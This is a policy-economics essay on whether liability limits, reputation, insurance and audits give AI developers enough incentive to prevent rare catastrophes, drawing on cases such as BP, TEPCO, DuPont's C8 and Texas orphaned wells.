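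Boomhower roughly estimates the harm from an abandoned well at $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk of contaminating groundwater. Plugging a well and cleaning up the site cost the state about $14,300 on average, and he notes that the original producer could usually have done it for less. If these figures are roughly right, small producers had been skipping a precaution worth about eight times its cost. He warns that the estimate of harm rests on strong assumptions, especially about how often abandoned wells leak.

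A bond gives a producer a reason to plug a well only if losing the bond would cost more than plugging. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* compares Texas bonds of $2 per foot of well depth with plugging costs of about $16 per foot in 2024. At those rates, a 5,000-foot well would have a $10,000 bond and cost about $80,000 to plug, so a firm that is closing anyway would save about $70,000 by abandoning it.

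### BP and TEPCO

The polluters in these studies caused many small harms. Two disasters, eleven months apart, show what happened when large companies caused very large ones.

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. BP, which operated the well, had been worth roughly $190 billion, and its share price fell by more than half in ten weeks. Economists led by Richard Bishop later put the damage to natural resources at $17.2 billion, based on what American households said they would pay to prevent a similar spill. People who worked in fishing and tourism also lost income.

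BP estimated in 2016 that the spill had cost it $61.6 billion before tax, including cleanup, compensation and fines. This was about a third of the company's value before the spill. BP paid by selling assets and temporarily suspending its dividend, and it survived. Its cost after tax was $44 billion, so governments bore almost $18 billion through lower tax receipts. Other companies also contributed, including Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well and paid BP $4 billion.

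American law at the time capped an oil company's liability for economic and environmental damage from a spill at $75 million, excluding cleanup costs, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP agreed early on not to rely on the cap. It was under heavy political pressure and had a large American business to protect, so its continuation value may have helped victims collect money they would otherwise have had to fight for in court.

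The Fukushima disaster began on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded a nuclear power station owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Before the disaster, TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion ($42 billion at the time). In 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation, decontamination, waste storage and dismantling the reactors at ¥23.4 trillion, almost seven times as much. In 2019 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, had estimated that the final bill could be between ¥35 trillion and ¥81 trillion.

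Japanese law placed no limit on TEPCO's liability, but it required financial cover of only ¥120 billion for the site, about half a percent of the government's later cost estimate. The state set up a public body to advance TEPCO the money for compensation. In 2012 that body put another ¥1 trillion into the company and took a majority of the voting rights. TEPCO's share price had fallen by more than 90 percent, but the old shareholders kept a reduced stake.

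TEPCO is nominally still paying most of the cost. When the official cost estimate was ¥21.5 trillion in 2016, the government's plan assigned about ¥16 trillion to TEPCO and most of the rest to other electricity companies. TEPCO can owe several times its former value only because the state kept it in business, bears the interest on the advances and lets it repay them over decades. The electricity companies recover part of the cost from their customers. The ¥16 trillion also includes ¥4 trillion that the government hoped to raise by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit. So although TEPCO formally owes most of the money, its shareholders in 2011 could lose no more than the ¥3.4 trillion their shares were worth.

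The two outcomes fit the idea of a loss ceiling, since BP's costs were below its value and TEPCO's were far above its own. They are much weaker evidence about how a firm's stake affects its care. BP was worth enough to pay for the harm in full, and in the model such a firm takes proper precautions. Yet the presidential commission that investigated the spill found that BP and its contractors had made a series of risky decisions that saved time and money. BP's large stake did not stop people inside the company from misjudging the danger or putting the schedule first.

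TEPCO may also have misjudged its risk. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the defences assumed about six. The company asked for more study and built no barrier. Suppose a barrier would have cost ¥30 billion and prevented the disaster. Shareholders faced a loss of ¥3.4 trillion, so the barrier would have been worth building for them alone if the chance of such a tsunami during the plant's remaining life was at least 0.9 percent. For society, which faced a loss of ¥23.4 trillion, the threshold was 0.13 percent. The loss ceiling can explain TEPCO's decision only if its managers put the chance between those two figures. If they did not believe the calculation, having more to lose might not have changed their decision.

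### How far this applies to AI developers

Most of the firms that changed their behaviour in Texas and after *Bestfoods* were small or close to insolvency. The largest Texas producers hardly reacted to the bond, presumably because they could already pay for the harm they were likely to cause. A large AI developer could also pay for ordinary accidents, so these studies give little reason to expect that limited liability would make it careless about preventing them.

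A developer facing a catastrophe is in a position closer to the small driller's. Boomhower puts the cost of one contaminated water source at about $4.3 million, 160 times the annual revenue of a producer at the top of the smallest fifth. But nobody has observed how a company worth more than a trillion dollars responds to a risk that far beyond its means, so applying the Texas results to it depends on the model being right.

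The polluters were also neglecting well-understood precautions. An oil producer knows that an old well needs plugging and roughly what that will cost, but an AI developer may not know which precautions would prevent a catastrophe, or whether any would. If the developer's managers spend too little because they think the danger is remote, as TEPCO's may have done, increasing its liability would help only if the threat led them to examine the risk more seriously.

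Insurers could price the Texas bonds because producers had long records of violations and abandoned wells, but they would have no such record for AI catastrophes. Even with better information, insurers do not always make their customers safer. Trout, who broadly favours using insurance to regulate AI, notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win business and encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information. Researchers would also lack data. Akey and Appel could detect a change of a few percent because they had yearly figures for thousands of plants, whereas a comparable fall in care at a handful of AI developers could easily go unnoticed.

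The ways of keeping wealth away from victims apply more directly to AI. A developer could leave risky uses of its models to small companies that run them under licence, much as the manufacturer in the earlier example handed its cleaning to a contractor. If an accident followed, the company operating the system might have almost nothing, and the victims would have to persuade a court that the developer was also responsible. A developer would find it harder to separate itself from the danger of building the model. An oil company can sell an ageing well because the well is worth little to it, but an AI developer's most dangerous model may also be its most valuable asset. If the developer moved the model into a subsidiary, victims could claim much of the company's value too, unless the parent kept the profits and the computers.

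## What AI developers could lose and what a catastrophe could cost

A big AI developer's ability to pay for a catastrophe, as BP could for its disaster and TEPCO could not, depends on how the company's value compares with the harm. Investors put a value on the developers, although it changes quickly. The harm is harder to estimate because no AI catastrophe has happened, so the best available figures come from disasters with other causes.

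### What the owners could lose

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Magyar Nemzet's *Minden korábbi rekordot megdöntött az Anthropic tőzsdei bevezetése* (2026) reported that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That figure is *fully diluted*, meaning it counts existing shares and those the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. By 4 December the share price had reached $126, and *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report, put the company's market value at about $1.66 trillion.

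Those two values are based on different share counts. Dividing each by its share price gives about 18 billion shares at the listing but only 13 billion in December, so the December figure seems to leave out shares that do not exist yet. With those shares included, Anthropic was worth about $2.3 trillion on 4 December. Its loss ceiling probably lies between the two December figures. The lower figure leaves out what employees would lose on their options. The higher, fully diluted figure overstates the loss because it values each option as a whole share, even though the holder must still pay to use it.

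The ceiling on a developer's losses also moves with its share price. Anthropic's shares traded as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $126 nine days later. In the judgment-proof model, that rise of about 70 percent increased the company's incentive to prevent a catastrophe by the same proportion. Its managers are unlikely to have planned safety spending around a week's trading, but a long slump would matter more.

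OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is private. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, and in September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because of limited interest, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reported on 1 December that the deal was still unfinished, so the $1.25 trillion is an asking price. It is unclear whether that figure is fully diluted.

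Google's parent company, Alphabet, is larger than either. Its market value, counting only existing shares, passed $4 trillion in January 2026. Most of that value comes from advertising and other businesses that have little to do with building advanced models. If an AI catastrophe threatened the whole company, Alphabet would therefore have more to lose than a specialist developer.

### What a catastrophe could cost

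The largest recent computer failure cost far less than these AI developers are worth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, worked out which companies the failure had hit and how much business they had lost. It estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The estimate leaves out smaller companies and those based abroad.

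A deliberate attack could do much more damage. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system. They estimated that world economic output over five years would be $3.5 trillion lower than without the attack. This is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The losses vary widely because they depend on assumptions about how long payments would stop and how far the disruption would spread.

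The $125 billion estimate for Hurricane Katrina is in 2005 dollars and would be around $200 billion at today's prices. The US government's weather agency calculates such figures by taking what insurers paid and scaling it up to account for underinsured and uninsured property. The estimate includes losses from damaged buildings, vehicles and crops and from interrupted business, but it assigns no value to the lives of the more than a thousand people who died.

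Deaths and illness account for about half of the $16 trillion estimate for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers made the estimate in October 2020 by adding four losses:

- $7.6 trillion in lost economic output, from official forecasts
- $4.4 trillion for 625,000 early deaths, at $7 million each
- $2.6 trillion for lasting illness among survivors
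- $1.6 trillion for anxiety and depression

They expected the pandemic to end by the autumn of 2021. About 1.2 million Americans eventually died, which would nearly double the second item, but the economy recovered faster than forecast. The total is therefore a reasonable but inexact guide to the size of the loss.

The $7 million per death is a *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from how much money people accept for taking small risks of death. Suppose workers in a dangerous job earn $1,300 a year more than similar workers elsewhere and face an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Ten thousand of them receive an extra $13 million for one expected death, which makes the value of a statistical life $13 million. The US Department of Transportation has recently used a figure close to this. At $13 million each, about 130,000 deaths would equal Anthropic's market value of $1.66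 trillion.

At $13 million per death, ten million deaths would amount to a loss of $130 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. This method is doubtful at that scale because it measures how people trade money against a slightly higher chance of dying, which is weak evidence of what they would pay to avoid losing a large part of their society. The true loss from mass death is probably higher than this calculation suggests.

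The table divides each harm by the most a developer's owners could lose. A figure above 1 means the harm is greater than that amount. The smallest developer is hypothetical.

| Harm | Estimated cost | Developer worth $10 billion | OpenAI ($1.25 trillion sought) | Anthropic ($1.66 trillion) | Alphabet ($4 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage | $5.4 billion | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
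| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 12.5 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Attack on a payments system | $3.5 trillion | 350 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Coronavirus pandemic, US only | $16 trillion | 1,600 | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Ten million deaths | $130 trillion | 13,000 | 104 | 78 | 33 |

Using Anthropic's fully diluted value of $2.3 trillion would lower its figures by just over a quarter, but none would move from above 1 to below it. For the three large companies, the ceiling starts to matter only when the cost of a harm is at some point above that of a hurricane. If one of them caused harm on the scale of the pandemic, its owners would bear between a thirteenth and a quarter of the cost.

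The company would bear even that share only if it lost everything it is worth, in court or through lost trade. Courts would not award damages for all the harm in the table. American courts usually refuse to compensate businesses that lose trade because an accident damaged someone else's property, and lost output makes up almost half of the pandemic estimate. Payments for deaths can also be far below the value of a statistical life. The federal fund for victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks paid families an average of about $2.1 million per death.

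Victims would also have to show which company caused the harm. Trout thinks that under current law developers would probably escape liability for many harms caused by several AI systems interacting, because those harms would be so hard to attribute to anyone. If a developer expected to escape liability and keep its customers, having a trillion dollars more to lose would give it no extra reason to be careful.

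### What would be left for victims

Most of a developer's market value is expected profit, which victims could not collect if a catastrophe drove customers away or led a government to shut the company's models down. Selling the company's other assets might not raise much either. Trout points out that specialist developers' assets are largely algorithms, brands and expertise. These lose much of their value in a bankruptcy, and staff can leave for a rival because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. The company might also find no buyer for a model that had just caused a catastrophe, or none that a government would allow. Victims would therefore depend mainly on the company's cash.

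Anthropic has an unusual amount of cash. On 26 October 2026, it disclosed its finances in its S-1, the document that American companies file before listing their shares. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the filing's figures for 30 June: $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. The listing and a private share sale then raised more than $107 billion. The total is about $240 billion, before fees and anything Anthropic has spent since June, which is only about a seventh of its market value in early December.

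Other creditors would have a claim on that money too. Anthropic's commitments to rent computers include at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, by some point in 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Estimates of the total vary with the agreements they include. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives $475 billion, most of it under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel, while Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion and The Korea Times nearly $900 billion.

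If a bankrupt company abandons a long-term contract, the supplier can claim damages and generally shares the company's remaining assets with accident victims and other creditors. Suppose Anthropic owes full compensation for an accident that does $200 billion of damage. If its customers stay, it can pay the whole amount from its $240 billion and raise more money from investors afterwards. Its owners then lose about $200 billion.

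But if the accident closes the business, and suppliers claim $450 billion for the computing contracts, total claims come to $650 billion. Each claimant receives about 37 cents on the dollar, so the victims get $74 billion. If the suppliers can rent half the computers to somebody else, their claims fall and the victims get $113 billion. Either way, the owners lose $1.66 trillion. The larger reputational penalty gives the owners more than eight times as much reason to prevent the accident, but the victims receive about half of what they are owed, or less.

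Delay would further reduce the money available to victims. Anthropic expected to be paying SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. If the victims' lawsuits took two years, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI more than $74 billion before the victims received anything, and if it had lost many of its customers, much of that would have to come from its savings. Setting aside $50 billion for victims in advance would keep that money from being spent elsewhere, but it would not raise the loss ceiling, because the owners already stood to lose that money.

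### What insurance would add

Insurance could add to what victims collect, but developers have had trouble buying it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a 2025 Financial Times report, says OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for new AI risks. That would pay for about 0.25% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. OpenAI was considering *self-insurance*, or setting aside some of its own money for claims. This helps victims only if the company could not otherwise have paid them, or if it keeps the money out of other creditors' reach.

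Policies written specifically for AI are smaller still. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the report, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells that much. He has a product to promote, but the broker Marsh, which arranges insurance for buyers, also finds too little cover available.

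Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its existing insurance policies might not cover all its liabilities. After a catastrophe, it added, even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, as quoted in the National Law Review. Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable danger before they sell shares, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists of risks are common. The warning alone is therefore weak evidence, but the insurers' own figures support it.

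Trout found that the largest individual policies for property damage and liability, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, pay out a few billion dollars. Companies that combine several policies can get at most about $20 billion in coverage. American insurers in these lines of business had about $1.1 trillion in *surplus*, the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay in claims. Even if they could spend all of it on one AI disaster, it would cover only 7 percent of the pandemic estimate, and they would have nothing left for unexpectedly large claims from storms, fires and car crashes.

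A policy's total limit can also overstate what it would pay for a single disaster. In Trout's example, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach and faces 50 lawsuits. The insurer owes at most $5 million for all 50 because they come from the same error. A catastrophe that began with one flaw in one model might also count as a single claim.

Much of the present insurance cover for AI is *silent*, meaning that an ordinary policy neither promises to pay for AI losses nor rules them out. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is silent. American courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, so these policies can still pay for AI losses. But insurers are rewriting them, and by mid-2026 had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI, covering general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's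 IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some exclude any claim "arising out of" AI-generated output, which could include accidents in which AI played only a small part. Many of these exclusions are optional, and it is unclear how many policies contain them.

Older exclusions may matter more in a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* notes that cyber policies also usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage. If criminals used an AI system to shut down a hospital's power supply, a cyber insurer might pay to restore the computers but not compensate the families of patients who died. Insurance sold specifically for AI can leave gaps too. Some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and some exclude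 systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain, an exclusion that would be a serious problem for a developer.

### Which developers could pay $20 billion

In a December 2025 paper, Trout tested whether developers were judgment-proof by asking which of them could pay damages at the $20 billion limit, an amount insurers could feasibly cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since they had annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether the specialist companies could was much less certain. Trout's figures, mostly from the first half of 2025, put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion and its annualized revenue at about $2 billion. He thought a sudden $20 billion bill could plausibly bankrupt the company unless investors provided more money.

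Anthropic would now pass the test easily. Its cash and short-term investments in June 2026 were more than six times the $20 billion, enough to cover the original cost of Hurricane Katrina. The company has already had to pay one large claim, a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied, which equals about 1 percent of those holdings.

OpenAI was a borderline case in 2025, when investors valued it at $300 billion. Trout thought it would probably have lacked the cash and depended on investors, who might have withdrawn instead. OpenAI has raised $122 billion in 2026 and would probably pass today, but by a smaller margin than Anthropic. Its latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. At that rate, damages of $20 billion would equal about four and a half months of OpenAI's losses. It would also have to raise more money when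 investors already doubt its valuation.

Musk's xAI had little revenue in 2025, but Trout thought it safer than most startups because it had a very rich owner and a large supercomputer. It now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Smaller developers remain exposed. By Trout's figures, the French company Mistral was worth about $6 billion, so a $20 billion claim would have been more than three times its value.

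Trout had previously treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, but the results changed his mind. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run their companies very differently if the law required OpenAI and xAI to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence distort decisions more than any shortage of assets does.

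That is a good argument about accidents costing $20 billion, and it has become stronger as developers have grown richer. The largest companies can now pay for most accidents that anyone can describe in detail, including a software failure many times worse than CrowdStrike's. But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, not because it reflects how much damage an AI system could do. A company that passes his test could still have far too little money to pay for an attack on the payments system or a pandemic.

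Smaller developers could be unable to pay for even a much less harmful accident. An accident that Alphabet could cover with a few months' revenue would put a company worth $10 billion in the position of Boomhower's oil producers. A developer's models can also become dangerous before the company becomes rich. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Trout estimates that a $20 billion bill might have bankrupted the company at the time.

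## Why a clean record says little about rare failures

Customers can often judge how careful a developer is from its everyday faults, because there are enough of them to compare. But a catastrophe may be so unlikely in any one year that careful and careless developers have identical records for decades.

Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1 percent chance. An observer knows these figures but not which developer is which. She watches one of them, starting with a 50 percent chance that it is the safer one. The more dangerous developer gets through a year without a catastrophe with probability 0.99, and the safer one with probability 0.999. Under *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, each clean year multiplies the odds that she is watching the safer developer by the ratio of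 those two numbers, about 1.009:

odds after n clean years = (0.999/0.99)^n

After five clean years the odds are 1.046 to 1, so the probability has risen from 50 percent to about 51 percent. It reaches 61 percent after 50 clean years and 71 percent after 100. To be 95 percent sure, she needs odds of 19 to 1, which would take about 325 clean years.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety because the more dangerous developer usually has one too. Its chance of five clean years is 95.1 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for the safer developer. A customer who initially expected an average risk of 0.55 percent a year would lower that estimate only to 0.54 percent after five clean years, so a careful developer could hardly charge more for its clean record.

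The wait depends on the difference between the two yearly risks and hardly at all on their ratio. If the safer developer could never cause a catastrophe, the observer would still need 293 years. If both risks were ten times smaller, she would need about 3,270 years. Pooling the records of ten developers would give her 50 years of evidence in five years, but she would learn about the average developer rather than which one to avoid. Developers also keep replacing their models, and a clean year with an old model is poor evidence about a more capable new one.

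A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than a clean record, cutting the probability that she was watching the safer developer from 50 percent to 9 percent. But by then the harm would already have happened. The prospect of losing trust can prevent that harm only if the developer takes it seriously throughout the years before a catastrophe.

### When customers learn only from failures

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a firm whose customers cannot see its product's quality or how much it invests in that quality. The firm's reputation is the probability customers assign to the product being good, and they pay more when it is higher. Investment takes time to work because quality can change only when the existing quality becomes obsolete, which happens at random moments. The new quality is high only if the firm is investing at that moment.

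In one version of the model, a bad product occasionally breaks down and a good one never does, so a breakdown wipes out the firm's reputation. High quality protects against this, which matters more to a firm with more reputation to lose, so only firms above a certain level of reputation invest in quality. In the long run, according to Wolitzky's lecture notes *Reputation in Markets* (2024), trusted firms keep investing and become more trusted, while a firm that breaks down stops investing for good. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite some evidence of this pattern on eBay, where sellers who receive one bad review become more likely to receive others and to leave.

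So reputation can sustain care even if customers learn only from failures. But those failures have to be frequent enough. In a 2010 draft of the paper, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn derive the condition under which a fully trusted firm invests:

λμ(1 − c) / [r(r + λ + μ)] > c

Here c is the yearly cost of investing, as a share of a fully trusted firm's revenue, and r is the interest rate. On average, a bad product breaks down μ times a year and quality becomes obsolete λ times a year. A trusted firm with a good product is worth (1 − c)/r. With a bad product, its value is lower by a fraction μ/(r + λ + μ), because a breakdown may come before the firm has a chance to renew its quality. Investing is profitable if that loss in value, multiplied by the rate at which chances to renew quality arrive, exceeds c.

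The table shows the most that a fully trusted firm would spend if quality becomes obsolete once a year on average and the interest rate is 15 percent.

| How often a bad product breaks down | Most the firm would spend on quality, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 76% |
| Once in 10 years | 35% |
| Once in 100 years | 5.4% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.6% |

In each row, spending up to 87 percent of revenue would be worthwhile for the firm and its customers combined. Once breakdowns are rare, the firm's own limit falls almost in proportion to their frequency, even though a breakdown would still destroy its entire reputation. This restates the minimum stake from the earlier section.

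The model also assumes that a careful firm never fails. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when good products sometimes break down too, firms stop investing in quality once customers are nearly certain it is high, because those customers attribute a failure to bad luck. In the Bayesian example, an observer who was 99 percent sure that a developer was the safer one would still be 91 percent sure after a catastrophe. Real customers might react far more strongly, and a government might close the developer regardless of its record.

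Parts of the reputation model fit AI developers well. Outsiders see little of a developer's safety work, and what it does this year affects the AI models it sells later. But the reputation model assumes that customers pay for the same quality that prevents breakdowns. An AI developer's customers pay mainly for what its AI models can do. They learn about those capabilities from successes as well as failures, so a developer can gain their trust without becoming safer.

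### Steady profits from hidden risks

A fund manager can make money by taking a rare, large risk because a clean record is weak evidence that he isn't taking one. Suppose he puts $100 million of his clients' money into safe government bonds and sells insurance against an event that has a 10 percent chance of happening each year and would cost the fund everything. If he charges a fair premium, about $11 million a year, he beats the bonds by about 11 percentage points in nine years out of ten. If he takes a fifth of that gain, he earns about $2.2 million in each of those years. His clients do no better than the bonds on average, even before his fees. But he has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years without a loss, and his record would then look the same as that of a manager who beat the bonds through skill.

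Clients might try to protect themselves by holding back the manager's fees for five years and cancelling them if the fund collapsed. He would still have a 59 percent chance of collecting about $11 million without risking any of his own money. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that unskilled managers can still capture substantial fees when clients postpone payment, claw back bonuses or impose penalties for poor results. No pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their past returns alone, so clients have to see what a manager holds and how he trades.

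Hedge fund returns suggest that this kind of risk-taking is common. The 2012 study *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* finds that funds which lose value when the danger of a crash is high earn over 6 percent a year more than funds protected against crashes. The funds that suffered most in the 1998 crisis also did predictably worse than others in 2007–2008. Much of the extra return therefore looks like payment for selling disaster insurance. This doesn't show that the managers deceived anyone, since some clients may have knowingly accepted the risk.

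Being highly trusted doesn't necessarily make a manager more careful. In the model from *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (2015), star funds use their status to charge investors more and expose them to tail risk. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's bad-news model, by contrast, the most trusted firms are the ones that invest in quality. The models probably differ because a fund manager can profit from risks that fall on his investors, while a firm in the bad-news model bears the loss of its own reputation.

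An AI developer that skips precautions against rare disasters resembles the fund manager selling insurance. It saves money or time every year, grows faster than a careful rival and has the same safety record. But the manager keeps his past fees when the fund collapses, whereas a developer's owners lose the value of the shares they still hold. The manager also knows what he has sold, while a developer may sincerely believe that its models are safe, in which case rules against deception would not help. Finally, a fund's clients can refuse to invest until they see its positions, but the bystanders who would suffer most of the harm from an AI catastrophe have no such bargaining power.

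### Losses that come years later

Delay weakens the threat further, because a firm counts a dollar lost in ten years as less than a dollar lost today. If a company's owners require a return of 15 percent a year, a loss of $1.5 trillion in ten years is equivalent to a loss of about $371 billion today ($1.5 trillion / 1.15^10). With that delay, the precaution that was worth $7.5 billion a year to the owners in the earlier example is worth less than $1.9 billion a year.

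The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 5 percent, the same loss is worth $921 billion today. The calculation also holds the loss at $1.5 trillion, although the company may grow. If it grew by 15 percent a year and paid no dividends, its owners would have about $6.1 trillion to lose after ten years, which is worth $1.5 trillion today. Delay therefore weakens a fixed penalty, such as a damages award, more than it weakens the threat of losing a growing business.

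But owners can take money out while they wait. Dividends they have already received are safe from a later collapse, and an owner who sells before the harm appears can escape the loss altogether. If the company's record is clean, the buyer may pay a price that doesn't reflect the hidden risk.

### DuPont and C8

DuPont, an American chemical company, had an excellent reputation throughout the decades when it polluted the drinking water around one of its plants. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents from lawsuits to work out whether polluting made financial sense to the company when it decided to continue.

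From 1951 DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make nonstick Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical did not break down in the environment and built up in the human body. In 1981, after a study found eye and nostril defects in rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with C8. Two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not alert the authorities or the people living nearby. In 1984 its employees quietly collected tap water from the area and found C8 in it.

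The heads of DuPont's business units met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, burn the waste in an incinerator or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on, and DuPont more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimate that building and running the incinerator would have cost $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They estimate the health harm to the 70,000 most exposed people at $369 million, excluding environmental damage and harm to people who lived farther away. The incinerator would therefore have been worth building for society even if it had prevented only about a twentieth of that health harm.

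DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion, mostly in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8 percent, the interest rate on short-term US government debt in 1984, these payments were worth about $100 million at the time of the meeting. The incinerator would have saved the company money only if the chance of detection and punishment was above about 19 percent (18.8/100). Shapira and Zingales also write that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was equivalent to $100 million in 1984, but at their interest rate it would have been worth only about $46 million. DuPont's actual payments were worth $100 million because it paid so much of the money in 2005, earlier than 2017.

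The 19 percent threshold leaves out reputational penalties. If DuPont had expected to lose another $100 million in business, in 1984 dollars, the threshold would have fallen to about 9 percent. But the calculation assumes that the incinerator would have prevented every later payment, even though DuPont had already been releasing C8 for 33 years. If it would have prevented only half of those payments, the threshold would have been 38 percent.

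Nobody knows what probability the managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19 percent, because it took a series of unlikely events to hold DuPont to account:

- A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies.
- DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realizing that the other side could obtain them.
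- West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The lawyers for the residents spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people.

If each of the four events that exposed DuPont had an independent 50 percent chance, all four would occur about 6 percent of the time. The chance of exposure might have been higher, since other events could also have exposed the company. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that reported chemical risks late. They filed 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. Concealment was evidently common, and regulators had caught little of it.

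Hardly anyone outside DuPont knew about C8, so the threat of a bad reputation did not stop the company. Academic chemists had little information about it, and local newspapers depended on DuPont's advertising. By the time the national press took up the story in 2003, 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched press coverage for the executives who had sent or received the internal documents. They found only one named in connection with C8, the former chief medical officer, and the business managers had overruled his side of the argument. A manager in 1984 who cared only about his career would therefore have had little to fear from later press coverage.

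DuPont's good name may have helped it afterwards, because people are more inclined to treat bad news about a respected firm as an isolated mistake. Shortly before it lost the first trial over residents' illnesses, DuPont moved the C8 business into a new company, Chemours, to which it now refers journalists' questions.

DuPont's record looked clean because outsiders could not see the steady harm C8 was doing. An AI catastrophe would be rare and probably obvious, so an AI developer's record may be clean because no catastrophe has happened yet. The DuPont case is therefore good evidence about delay and concealment, but it cannot show how firms respond to tail risk.

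### Learning from near misses, audits and tests

Observers can learn which developers are dangerous before a catastrophe happens, using near misses, audits (outside inspections of how a developer works) and *evaluations*, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves. If this evidence arrives often enough, the Bayesian calculation gives a very different result.

Suppose each catastrophe is matched by an average of a hundred near misses with the same causes. The more dangerous developer in the example then has about one near miss a year, and the safer one has about one every ten years. An observer who hears about all of them would need only 3.3 years without a near miss, instead of 325 years without a catastrophe, to be 95 percent sure that she was watching the safer developer. Three near misses in five years would make her 92 percent sure that she was watching the more dangerous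 one.

Evaluations could be faster still, since testers can run the same situation many times. If a test makes a carelessly built system misbehave in 20 percent of runs and a carefully built one in 2 percent, 15 clean runs raise the probability that the system is the careful kind from 50 to 95 percent. An audit can also show what precautions a developer takes, which is the AI equivalent of seeing a fund manager's positions. Foster and Young's result that past returns cannot separate good managers from bad ones is therefore a reason to have audits.

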